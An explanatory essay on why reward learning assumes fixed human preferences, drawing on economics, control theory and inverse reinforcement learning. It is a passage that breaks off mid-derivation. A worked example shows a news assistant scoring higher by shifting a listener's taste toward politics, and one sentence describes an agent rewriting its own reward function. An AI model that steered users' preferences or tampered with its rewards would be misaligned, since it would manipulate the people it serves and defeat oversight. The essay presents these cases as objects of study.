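# How fixed human preferences became the standard assumption in reward learning

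## What it means to treat human preferences as fixed

Reward learning is a group of methods in artificial intelligence (AI) for building systems that act on what a person wants when nobody has written those wants down. Engineers use these methods to infer a rule for scoring outcomes from the person's behaviour, or from judgments such as "this answer is better than that one", and then train a system to score well. This is useful when the rule is hard to write by hand. A programmer can write the score of a chess game in a line or two, but nobody knows how to do the same for a helpful answer or considerate driving.

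Most of these methods assume that what a person wants stays the same before, during and after her dealings with the system. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe existing practice as modelling human preferences with a single, static function and training the AI to maximise it. Hardly anyone defends this as a description of people. Carroll and colleagues note that earlier work had already called it unrealistic, but they grant that it is convenient. Much of the convenience is mathematical, so it helps to start with the model of choice over time that reward learning adopted from older fields.

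### Agents, states and rewards

An agent, in this model, is anything that takes actions which affect what happens next. Take a piece of software that reads the news aloud: every morning it picks one story and plays it to its one user. The *state* is whatever about the situation bears on the choice, say the stories that came in overnight and the ones the user has already heard. The *action* is the pick. Once the assistant has played the story the world moves on to a new state, partly by chance, since nobody knows what will come in tomorrow. A *policy* is a rule that names an action for every state, or a probability for each possible action. The *reward function* gives a number to each situation and action, high for a story the user values and low for one she would rather have skipped. (Some authors let the number depend on the next state as well.)

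States, actions, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ and a reward function $R(s,a)$ together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. Solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. If the mornings go on without end the total can be infinite, so researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

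With $\gamma = 0.9$, tomorrow's reward counts for nine tenths of today's, and a reward a week from now for a little under half.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, list the assumptions implicit in describing the world this way. These include that the next state depends only on the present state and action (the Markov property) and that the transition probabilities do not change over time (stationarity). They defend stationarity by pointing to physics, whose laws researchers usually take to be the same at all times. The reward function does not change over time either, so $R(s,a)$ is the same in March as in November. When the function represents a person, this implies that her preferences are stationary and she values the same situation and action the same way at every time. The argument from physics does not support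 that claim, because it concerns only how the world works.

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the assumption of fixed preferences to the settings for which researchers designed reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial, error and reward. In those settings, engineers could treat rewards and costs as "stable and determinative", so that a given state and action always returned the same value. They object that human preferences change as people go through life.

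Treating preferences as fixed still allows what a person wants to vary with her situation. A user who does not want to hear the same story twice can have the same preferences throughout, because the state includes what she has already heard. Carroll and colleagues give the case of someone who does not want breakfast right after eating breakfast, and find it debatable whether that should count as a change of reward. A modeller who includes the right things in the state can explain much of everyday fickleness this way. The remaining cases are those where a person values a situation differently even though nothing the model records has changed.

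### Three rules for θ

To describe that case, write the reward function as $R_\theta$, where the parameter θ (theta) is a setting that determines what the person wants. Suppose the news listener's θ has two possible settings, a taste for local news and a taste for politics, with these invented rewards:

| | Local story | Political story |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for local news | 5 | 1 |
| Taste for politics | 1 | 8 |

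Stationarity is the claim that θ, which represents a listener's preferences, does not change. Exogeneity is the claim that the AI has no part in any change to θ. These two often come with a third claim, that one reward function can represent many people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) rejects both this third claim and stationarity when it calls human preferences "neither homogeneous nor static". But the two can fail separately: a million listeners could disagree with one another and never change their minds, and a single listener who starts out with a taste for local news could change hers. Representing many people with one reward function is a problem when language models are trained on many people's judgments, and is left for later. The discussion below concerns one listener.

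The simplest rule for θ is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t.$$

Here the assistant plays local news every morning and, with $\gamma = 0.9$, earns a discounted total of 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. The only difficulty is finding out which θ the listener has. This gets easier as evidence accumulates, because a choice she made two years ago is as informative as one she made yesterday.

Now let the next θ depend on the present one and on chance:

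$$\theta_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid\theta_t).$$

Suppose that each morning there is a 5% chance that a listener's taste for local news turns into a taste for politics, whatever the assistant plays. This is preference drift. Her taste is no longer stationary, but it is still exogenous, meaning the assistant can forecast it but not alter it. Evidence about her taste now becomes less useful with age. After thirty mornings, the chance that she still has her original taste is about 21%, so an assistant that studied her once and then stopped is probably playing the wrong stories. Planning stays easy, because nothing the assistant plays today affects her taste tomorrow. It does best to play whatever suits the taste she has now.

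An experiment in *PEARL* (2026) includes drift of this sort. Over the first three of ten rounds, the preferences of three quarters of the users shift towards an inverted version of their original scores, then stay fixed for the remaining seven. Every method tested lost reward sharply during the shift. The experimenters set the schedule beforehand and nothing the system did could change it, so this is a clear case of drift without influence. *PEARL* leaves out continual drift on the ground that real preferences settle after a transition. That may be a fair approximation over some months, but it looks doubtful over a lifetime, given the research Kanwal and Tran (2026) bring together in *Constructive Alignment* on how people reorganise what they care about from adolescence into old age.

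In the third rule the AI's action enters as well:

$$\theta_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid\theta_t,a_t).$$

If there is no drift, but a single political story permanently gives the listener a taste for politics, an assistant that never plays one still earns 50. An assistant that plays politics from the first morning earns 1 that day and 8 on every later day, provided each morning is scored by the taste she has that morning. Its discounted total is 1 + 0.9 × 80 = 73, so the assistant that changes her taste scores higher. (If the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 4/7, the later gains count for too little and the best policy leaves her taste alone.) This is preference influence, and it can happen without anyone intending it. The assistant's designers may have wanted only a high score. Under the third rule neither claim holds, and the person's preferences are, in Kanwal and Tran's phrase, "neither fixed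 nor exogenous".

It is not enough to look for $a_t$ in the formula for θ, because an action can also reach θ by way of the state. A month of political stories changes what the listener has heard and who she talks to about it, and those things may change her taste. Carroll and colleagues allow for this by having the world and the person move together, under one transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$, and by defining influence through a comparison. Take the probabilities of all the courses θ might follow if the AI only ever took a "do nothing" action. They call this the natural reward evolution. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it leads to different probabilities:

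$$P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ the policy of inaction.

An AI can influence a person's preferences even when they stay constant. If the listener would have drifted towards politics on her own, and the assistant's steady supply of local news keeps her where she was, the assistant has influenced her although her θ never changed. A weakness of the definition is that someone has to decide what counts as inaction. It could mean a news assistant that plays nothing, or a listener who has no assistant and picks up a newspaper instead. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is hard to specify in practice.

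Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put drift and influence side by side in one equation. They describe a person's values as a list of numbers $V$, and the AI assistant's record of those values as a second list $M$. In slightly simplified notation, the values change by

$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\Delta_{\text{own}}+\Delta_{\text{social}}+\Delta_{\text{learning}}+\alpha\,(M_t-V_t).$$

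The first three changes are the person's own small random movements, a pull towards the average of her neighbours, and an adjustment to what her society currently rewards. The last is the AI's influence, a pull towards the assistant's record of her. If α is zero for everyone, only drift remains. If α is above zero and the record lags behind the person, the assistant keeps her near her earlier values. The value of α was chosen for a simulation, not measured in real users, so the equation is better evidence that the two kinds of change can be separated in a model than that they can be separated in data.

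### Changes that are not changes in the person

Using separate symbols for the person's values ($V$) and the assistant's record of them ($M$) helps avoid a common confusion between the two. A reward model is a trained estimate of what the person wants, and the estimate can change while the person does not. Tomašev and colleagues' framework updates the record by the rule $M_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)M_t+\lambda V_t$. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the listener's values jump to a new point and stay there. The record needs seven updates to cover half the distance. With one update a day, the assistant's scores would shift daily for that week, and an observer who saw only the scores would think the listener's values were still changing.

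A reward model can also give inconsistent judgments when nobody's values have changed. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines models that favour one of two responses, then favour the other after a rewording that preserves the meaning. (In that paper, θ stands for the reward model's internal weights, as it often does in machine learning, and not for a person's preferences.) The AI may also interfere with the scoring machinery. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update to replace its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. The preferences of the manufacturer and the users stay the same.

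What a person wants can also change because she learns something. Suppose the listener likes a commentator because she values accuracy, and then learns that he made up his sources. She stops wanting to hear him, but she values accuracy as much as before. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that one-off judgments can mislead when the consequences of an answer only emerge later. A person who revises such a judgment may simply know more than she did. Kanwal and Tran therefore represent beliefs as $b_t$, separately from preferences, $\theta_t$. They also separate the AI's action from the design of the interaction (the order of the menu, the wording of a question), which people at the company choose and which can also change a user.

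Carroll and colleagues define θ more broadly, as a whole "cognitive state" that includes beliefs and emotions, because existing reward learning methods cannot separate these from preferences and end up learning the mixture. They admit that it seems strange to call a change of belief a change of reward function. The narrower θ is better for keeping the concepts distinct, but anyone who estimates θ from data will probably get something closer to the broad one.

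Finally, the feedback can change. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) set out to change it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits a reward model to people's comparisons and trains a system to score well on it. The fit is poor if people do not compare things the way the method assumes. The researchers showed people the quantities behind the assumed model of comparison, trained them to follow a particular model, and reworded the question. Each intervention had a significant effect on the answers for at least one model of comparison. The researchers aimed to leave the underlying reward function unchanged, but it is hard to check whether they did because nobody can observe that function directly.

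*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart from answers alone. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, in sessions of 60 comparisons each, spread over up to two weeks. The analysis covered the 404 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison around 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

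Some of that is surely noise. But the researchers also fitted a small statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and the further apart two sessions were, the more their models differed. Constant noise would make neighbouring sessions differ as much as distant ones, so the way some participants made their choices was changing. Some came to rely on fewer features of the patients, which might have been a considered simplification or might have been boredom. An AI system meant to follow the person should follow the first and ignore the second, but it cannot distinguish them from the choices alone.

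### Adding θ to the state

A modeller who accepts that θ changes does not have to give up the MDP. She can make θ part of the state. Define an enlarged state $\tilde{s}=(s,\theta)$ and a new reward function

$$\tilde{R}(\tilde{s},a)=R_\theta(s,a).$$

For the news listener, $\tilde{R}$ is the table of four numbers given earlier, and it is the same every morning. When her taste changes, she moves from the top row to the bottom one, just as the world moves from a state with a fresh local story to a state without one. The transition function over the enlarged states can also be stationary, whether θ drifts or the assistant influences it. In the 5% example, the 5% stays the same even when the listener's taste changes. A changing preference can therefore be treated as a fixed function of a larger state, and every method for solving MDPs still applies in principle. In practice, θ is hidden, and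 the assistant has to infer it from what the listener says and does.

The table scores each morning by the person's taste that morning, but other scoring rules are possible. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any rule that scores a whole course of events, including changes in θ, some ordinary MDP has the same optimal policies, provided its state can record the entire history so far. The enlarged state can therefore represent a change of preference, but it does not determine which of the person's preferences should count.

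## Fixed tastes in economics and stable costs in control theory

Economists were inferring preferences they could not observe directly long before anyone trained a reward model. They see what a person buys and at what price, but to predict the next purchase from an earlier one, they must assume that the person's tastes stay the same.

### Revealed preference

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of the consumer on purchases alone, with no reference to utility as a feeling in the buyer's head. Later that year he described the theory as resting on three postulates, in a passage that Wong, in *New theory*, reproduces. Economists now call its central idea the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a shopper buys basket $x^1$ when she could have afforded a different basket, $x^2$. She has revealed that she prefers $x^1$, so she should not buy $x^2$ on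 another day when $x^1$ is within her budget. If $p^1$ and $p^2$ are the prices on the two days,

$$p^1\cdot x^1\ge p^1\cdot x^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad p^2\cdot x^1>p^2\cdot x^2.$$

Suppose that one Monday tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and the shopper buys two packets of tea and four of coffee for £10. The next Monday the prices are swapped, and she buys four of tea and two of coffee, again for £10. On each day the other day's basket would have cost her only £8, so she has revealed that she prefers each basket to the other.

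An economist who assumes that a shopper's tastes are fixed has to call her inconsistent when her purchases on different Mondays conflict. If her tastes can change, she may simply have gone off coffee. But if they can change every week, any series of purchases fits the theory, and none could count against it. The formula assumes fixed tastes because it dates the prices and baskets but not the preference.

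Economists need the same assumption when they compare several people instead of several dates. An earlier essay on measuring marginal utility, in *Economic essays*, a volume in honour of the economist John Bates Clark, compares three families who face different incomes and prices in England and America. The comparison works only if the families' "appetites and tastes are the same".

A fixed preference can be defined in a way that allows for the coffee drinker's change of mind. Barten and Böhm (1982), in *Consumer Theory*, define a good by its physical characteristics, its place and its date (and, where the future is uncertain, by how events turn out). Coffee this Monday and coffee next Monday are then two different goods, and the coffee drinker can value one and not the other without any change in how she ranks whole plans. But she buys each dated good only once, so to learn anything from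 repeated purchases, the economist has to assume stationarity again, meaning that she ranks tea against coffee the same way at every date.

### Stigler and Becker's music lover

The best-known defence of fixed tastes came from two University of Chicago economists, Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They complain that explaining behaviour by changed tastes is too easy. If people buy more concert tickets and an economist attributes this to a growing love of music, the inquiry ends before anyone learns when to expect the same again. Stigler and Becker would have economists treat tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which "will be there next year, too", and look for the cause of any change in behaviour in prices and incomes. They admit that nobody can prove this directly, and ask readers to judge it as a research rule, by how much it explains.

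Acquired tastes are the obvious difficulty. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, and he took this to be a change in the man. Stigler and Becker offer a different account. In their model a listener does not want hours of music as such. She wants "music appreciation", $M$, which she produces herself out of listening time $t_m$ and a stock of skill and experience, $S_m$, that they call music capital. Her utility $U(M,Z)$, where $Z$ stands for everything else she enjoys, never changes. The capital does, because past appreciation and education $E$ build it up:

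$$M_j=M(t_{m,j},S_{m,j}),\qquad S_{m,j}=h(M_{j-1},M_{j-2},\ldots,E_j).$$

No shop sells appreciation, but it has a cost in time, which they call its shadow price. At age $j$ this is

$$\pi_{m,j}=\frac{w}{MP_{t,j}}-A_j,$$

where $w$ is what an hour is worth to her, $MP_{t,j}$ is the appreciation that one more hour produces, and $A_j$ is the value of the listening time she will save later because she is building up skill now. As her capital grows, each hour yields more, the price tends to fall, and she consumes more appreciation with the same tastes as before.

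For illustration, suppose appreciation equals hours times capital, leaving out $A_j$. If her capital doubles, a unit of appreciation that took an hour now takes half an hour. If her demand is elastic enough that she wants four times as much at half the price, her listening time doubles, and she looks like someone whose taste has grown. If she wants only 1.4 times as much, her listening time falls to about 0.7 of what it was.

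Heroin works the other way round in their model, because using it runs the capital down. If the capital halves, the same euphoria takes twice as much heroin and so costs twice as much. Suppose the user responds by cutting his demand for euphoria to 0.7 of its old level. He then needs 1.4 times as much heroin, so his use rises while his enjoyment falls. Stigler and Becker conclude that a tax on a harmful addictive good will change addicts' use relatively little and will mostly take their money, a prediction that doesn't follow from saying only that the addicts' tastes changed.

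In the language of MDPs, they have added the capital to the state, just as a modeller can add θ. Their listener values an hour of Bach more at forty than at twenty. An economist who left out the capital and estimated one constant value for that hour would be wrong about her. So their claim that tastes are stable doesn't support a model with a fixed reward function whose state leaves out how experience has changed the person.

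Fixed tastes also don't rule out influence by somebody else. The listener in Stigler and Becker's model chooses her own music and takes into account how it will affect her capital. If an assistant chose the music for her, the assistant would be building that capital. Becker and Murphy (1988) developed the addiction model further. Becker's later *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) used two stocks of capital, one for personal experience and one for social influences such as advertising and peer pressure.

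Gene Callahan objected in Mises Daily in 2001 that Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence". If a man preferred chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year, they can always say that his ice-cream capital has changed. The objection has some force, because nobody observes the capital directly, and a modeller who may invent a new stock for every puzzle can explain anything. Stigler and Becker found the same fault with explanations based on changing tastes. Their music and heroin models avoid it by tying the capital to past consumption, which economists can observe, and by drawing conclusions about prices.

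Assuming a fixed utility function also settles a moral question without much argument. Stigler and Becker conclude that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had stopped him. They can conclude this because they use the same utility function to evaluate his life with heroin and his life without it. If heroin changes what he wants, someone first has to decide whether to evaluate those lives by the preferences he had before using it or the ones he had after.

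### Preferences that survive a change of policy

In the 1970s economists gained another reason to want fixed preferences. Governments relied on large forecasting models, sets of equations fitted to past data. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that such equations describe how people decided under the old policy. People will decide differently under a new one, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models" (quoted in Rust 2014, *The Limits of Inference with Theory*). Ragnar Frisch had made a similar complaint about Jan Tinbergen's equations in 1938, but Lucas's version did far more to discredit such models.

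The remedy, structural estimation, is to explain people's habits by things that stay the same when policy changes, which economists usually take to be preferences and technology. Economists estimate the preferences from behaviour under the old policy, then work out what someone with those preferences would do under the new one. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data alone cannot show what a lower tax would do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate other tax rates. This method assumes more than the weak axiom does, because tastes must stay fixed while the government changes people's circumstances. This is the exogeneity assumption, with a government in place of the AI.

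The standard example is the economist John Rust's 1987 study of bus engine replacement. Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and repeatedly had to decide whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the last replacement. An old engine costs more to run because of repairs and the disruption of breakdowns, while a new one costs a large sum at once. Rust set out to infer how Zurcher weighed these costs from when he replaced engines.

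A stripped-down version with invented figures shows the logic. Let a new engine cost 5 (in thousands of dollars) and let running costs be $g$ in its first year, $2g$ in its second, $3g$ in its third and so on. Ignoring discounting, a manager who replaces engines every $n$ years spends on average

$$\frac{5+g\,n(n+1)/2}{n}$$

per year. If he replaces them every three years, and three is the cheapest interval for him, $g$ must lie between 0.83 and 1.67. Now suppose the price of an engine rises to 12. For any $g$ in that range, the cheapest interval is four or five years. An analyst who had merely recorded the three-year habit would have forecast three.

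The forecast depends on $g$ staying the same when the price changes. That is a safe assumption for piston wear. But $g$ also includes how much the manager minds a breakdown, and he might well mind more if the city responded to higher engine prices by publishing a league table of stranded buses.

Real managers are less regular than this, and may treat two buses with the same mileage differently. Rust's solution was to give each option an extra reward, $\varepsilon(a)$, that Zurcher knows and the economist does not. If these extras follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the chance of choosing action $a$ is

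$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action including its later consequences and $\sigma$ is the size of the extras. With $\sigma=1$, if replacing an engine is worth 2 less than keeping it, Zurcher replaces it 12% of the time.

Rust let preferences change only in a very limited way, through the $\varepsilon$ terms, which economists call preference shocks. Given next month's mileage, next month's shock does not depend on this month's shock or on what Zurcher did. Zurcher's preferences can therefore vary from month to month, but nothing that happens to him has a lasting effect on them. Rawat and Rust say the reason for this restriction is computational. Researchers can now relax it, though doing so takes considerable computation.

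Rust acknowledges that structural models have a mixed record. He reports that Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model of schooling in Mexico only to families who received no attendance subsidy, and forecast the subsidy's effect on the other families reasonably well. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair used a model of contact lens salespeople to redesign their pay. The company adopted the plan, and revenue rose by 9%, about $12 million a year. These successes suggest that preferences can be stable enough to forecast the effects of moderate changes in pay or subsidies. Rust found few other successes as clear, and thought it was still uncertain how well the method works overall.

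### Economists who let tastes change

Other economists were already working on changing tastes. From about 1970, Robert Pollak and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker studied consumers whose present tastes depend on what they consumed before. For example, a coffee drinker might want two cups each week plus half as many as she drank the week before. If she starts from none, she drinks 2 cups in the first week, 3 in the second and 3.5 in the third, and eventually levels off at 4. If a price cut at first makes her want one extra cup a week, her habit eventually raises the increase to two cups. An economist who watched her for two weeks and assumed fixed tastes would greatly underestimate the long-run effect.

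Stigler and Becker could redescribe this habit as coffee capital. The two accounts would still differ on foresight. Stigler and Becker's consumer cuts down today if she hears that coffee will be expensive next year, while a shopper who does not think about her habits carries on as before. The accounts also differ on what is good for the consumer. Von Weizsäcker looked for a long-run preference that would explain where her consumption eventually settles, and hoped to judge policies by it. Pollak replied that such a preference, even where it exists, only describes her settled behaviour and gives no reason to think she is better off there.

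In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster attacked a different part of the theory. He discussed people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour, and called their preferences adaptive. Economists usually keep what a person wants separate from what she can get, and use her wants to evaluate changes in her options. If her options shape her wants, this procedure understates losses, because taking something away from people who have already given up on it appears to do them no harm. Elster distinguished the fox, whose wants change without his noticing, from someone who deliberately trains herself to be content with less. An observer cannot tell the two apart from their choices alone.

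In a long 1998 review, the American economist Samuel Bowles argued that institutions such as markets, firms and schools affect which habits and values people acquire, as well as distributing rewards. An economist who evaluates a reform by the preferences people had beforehand may therefore miss some of its effects.

Rust (2014) gives an example from his own field that fits Bowles's point. Robert Moffitt reported in a 1983 study that only 69% of the families eligible for a major welfare programme in the United States took part in it. Economists can make their models fit by adding a penalty for the stigma of claiming, which works in the model just like a preference. But governments can change the stigma. Rust says the Reagan and Clinton administrations used the media to stigmatise people who applied for disability and welfare benefits. An economist who uses an estimate of stigma from before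 such a campaign to forecast behaviour after it will get the wrong answer. Wolpin, whose models include such stigma terms, conceded in comments on Rust's review that some of his own policy experiments are not credible if the stigma changes along with the policy.

Rust concludes that there may be no parameters that every policy leaves unchanged. He reports James Heckman's reply that economists also have structural models of how preferences evolve. Whatever governs that evolution must then be assumed fixed instead, and Rust doubts that anyone knows what those fixed quantities would be.

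### Costs that an engineer writes down

In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled A. C. Pigou asking who would ever think of employing an economist to run a brewery. By 1970 firms were doing something close to that, under names such as operational research. An engineer would see a problem like Zurcher's as a control problem, where the aim is to steer a system over time to keep some total cost low.

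The difference is in where the cost comes from. Suppose an engineer is designing an autopilot. Let $x$ be how far the ship is off course and $u$ the correction by the rudder, with $\dot{x}=ax+u$, so that for positive $a$ the ship wanders further off if left alone. She decides that a squared unit of error is $q$ times as bad as a squared unit of rudder, and minimises

$$\int_0^\infty \left(q\,x^2+u^2\right)dt.$$

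The best rule is $u=-kx$, a correction in proportion to the error, with $k=a+\sqrt{a^2+q}$.

In 1964 Rudolf Kalman turned this problem round. Given a control rule that somebody is already using, is there a cost for which it is the best rule? Here the answer takes one line of algebra:

$$q=k^2-2ak.$$

With $a=1$, an autopilot with $k=3$ is optimal for someone who sets $q$ at 3. One with $k=1.5$ also keeps the ship on course, but it would require $q=-0.75$, meaning that its designer prefers being off course. Engineers use the term inverse optimal control for working out from behaviour whether any sensible cost explains it and, if so, which one.

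$q$ has no time subscript and doesn't need one, because the engineer chose the number and nothing the ship does will change her mind about it. She could let it vary, for instance with a heavier penalty near harbour, but she would write that schedule beforehand, so $q$ would at most drift and the ship would never influence it.

According to Rawat and Rust, researchers began applying the method to living bodies around 2010, including in an attempt to infer the costs behind people's arm movements. The formulas are the same, but $q$ now stands for something in a person, who tires and learns with practice. It was originally treated as constant because an engineer had chosen it, and that reason no longer applies.

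### Inheritance or coincidence

Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF to both fields. They say its optimisation methods come from control theory, while the idea that preferences can be quantified comes from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, through Jeremy Bentham, to the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They distinguish assumptions, which researchers state openly and ground in theory, from presumptions, which are common practice and mostly unstated. Their four assumptions are that human preferences exist, that people can measure them, that a higher reward means better behaviour, and that reward problems have optimal solutions.

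They list six presumptions:

1. Researchers can reach optimal solutions with finite data in complex environments.
2. Shifts in users' preferences over time and between contexts do not spoil reward functions as a target.
3. Comparisons between pairs of answers are an adequate basis for human values. (The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into scores.)
4. One model can represent many users by pooling their preferences.
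5. The model contains no preferences except those in the data collected for it.
6. Training extracts users' preferences uniformly.

Lambert and colleagues point out that economics and philosophy also supplied reasons to doubt the second presumption, that preferences are fixed. Albert Hirschman had argued that people have preferences about their own preferences, and Richard Pettigrew has written on how to choose when one's preferences will change. If the builders of RLHF did take fixed preferences from economics, they left out much of the work that questioned the assumption.

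Rawat and Rust give a different history for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the practice of inferring a reward function from behaviour. They say that IRL and the economists' structural models began independently and converged later. The economists started in the 1980s and wanted to forecast the effects of policies. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL algorithms in 2000. Their stated aims were to model how humans and animals learn and to build agents that behave well in a particular domain. Rawat and Rust describe Ng and Russell's work as building on the reinforcement learning of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, and trace a later, probabilistic version of IRL to an entropy principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes published in 1957.

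Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that Rust's type of model and the entropy version of IRL give identical choice probabilities, once the random terms have the right scale and average. An economist explains a person's variable choices by temporary shocks to what she wants, while an IRL researcher assumes that her wants are constant and that she randomises. Because the probabilities are identical, no record of states and actions can distinguish the two explanations.

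The details suggest that the fields reached this agreement independently rather than by copying. Economists and computer scientists separately proved that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust note that as late as 2024, a group of IRL researchers independently derived Rust's choice formula from economists' premises, apparently without knowing that it already existed. Even within machine learning, the links are weaker than one would expect, since Lambert and colleagues observe that papers on RLHF seldom mention IRL. The link from control theory is more direct, since guided cost learning, a 2016 method, merged inverse optimal control with IRL.

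The two histories are compatible if maximising a reward is treated separately from inferring one. Lambert and colleagues are right about the methods for maximising a reward. Rawat and Rust say that economists and reinforcement learning researchers both mostly use the stationary MDP that Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard introduced by 1960, in which the reward function $r(s,a)$ does not change over time. But the evidence favours the view that the two fields, building on this shared model, separately discovered how to infer rewards from what people do.

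Separate groups also had reason to settle on the same assumption, because the data can hardly support a weaker one. If a person has ten possible situations and two actions in each, perfect observation of her behaviour gives ten numbers: the probability of choosing the first action in each situation. A fixed reward function has twenty. Economists usually close the gap by treating the reward of one action in each situation as known, which Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". If her rewards may differ from month to month, there are 240 numbers to estimate from a year of observation, and only a twelfth of the data bears directly on each month.

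## Inverse reinforcement learning and its single reward function

Computer scientists took up the problem of inferring rewards in the late 1990s, when Russell (1998) posed the question behind inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. An answer would be useful for studying people and animals. It could also help a machine that learns a task by watching someone, because the machine may do better if it first works out what that person is trying to achieve.

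People can often demonstrate a skill that they cannot put into words. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks students: "What are you optimizing when you ride a bicycle?" Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples from the study of animals. Here the observer usually watches an expert or an animal with settled habits, so a constant reward is a natural first assumption. It is a bolder assumption for the later use of IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values. Owain Evans, a researcher who builds models of human planning, names Russell as the best-known proponent of this use.

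### Which rewards make a behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. For example, suppose a bee can fly to a patch of clover or a patch of lavender, and wherever it is, it chooses the lavender. The reward function $R$ assigns each patch one number, $R_C$ and $R_L$.

Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy. The value $V$ of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the bee goes next:

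$$V=R+\gamma PV,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which does the job of the number 1.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the rest of the proof. If the policy is optimal, the observed action must be at least as good in every state as any other action $a$. The bee gets the reward of its present patch whichever way it flies next, so that reward cancels and only the destinations matter: $PV\ge P_aV$, where $P_a$ is the matrix for action $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives

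$$(P-P_a)(I-\gamma P)^{-1}R\ge 0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a bee that starts at the clover makes one visit there and then 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to the lavender. A bee that starts at the lavender makes 10 discounted visits to it. Starting at the clover is therefore worth $R_C+9R_L$ and starting at the lavender is worth $10R_L$, so the condition simplifies to $R_L\ge R_C$.

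The assumption of stationarity enters through the term $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$. Written out in full, it is a sum over future steps:

$$V=R+\gamma PR+\gamma^2P^2R+\gamma^3P^3R+\cdots$$

$P^2$ gives the probabilities of where the bee will be after two flights, $P^3$ after three, and so on. The position changes from term to term, but every term contains the same $R$. This is why one can count all the future visits first and multiply them by the rewards afterwards. If the bee's tastes changed, the sum would be

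$$V_0=R_0+\gamma PR_1+\gamma^2P^2R_2+\cdots,$$

and there would be no single $R$ to solve for.

Even when $R$ does not change over time, many reward functions can satisfy the condition. The lecturer in the Indian Institute of Science course *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* asks students for an obvious reward that always satisfies it. A reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy, and their abstract describes it as a key issue for all their algorithms. The abstract does not mention rewards that change over time.

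Their remedy was to choose the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from worse ones, which linear programming can find efficiently. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives the lavender a reward of 1 and the clover −1. The bee's behaviour shows only that lavender is at least as good as clover. The size of the gap comes from the rule and the limits on the rewards.

Ng and Russell developed three algorithms. Two assume that the observer knows the whole policy; one of these represents the reward as a table of numbers, and the other as a weighted sum of known quantities. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is more realistic. They demonstrated the algorithms on simple problems with finite or continuous state spaces. Later researchers mostly kept the same set-up. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse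 reinforcement learning* (2023), they typically assume that a single reward function describes the agent's objectives and that a stationary policy describes its behaviour.

### Driving styles

Driving on a motorway involves too many states to give each one its own reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes each state by a short list of features $\phi(s)$, such as the car's lane and its distance from the nearest other car. The paper assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, and that the weights $w$ stay the same for the whole journey.

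Because $w$ does not change, it can come outside the sum over time:

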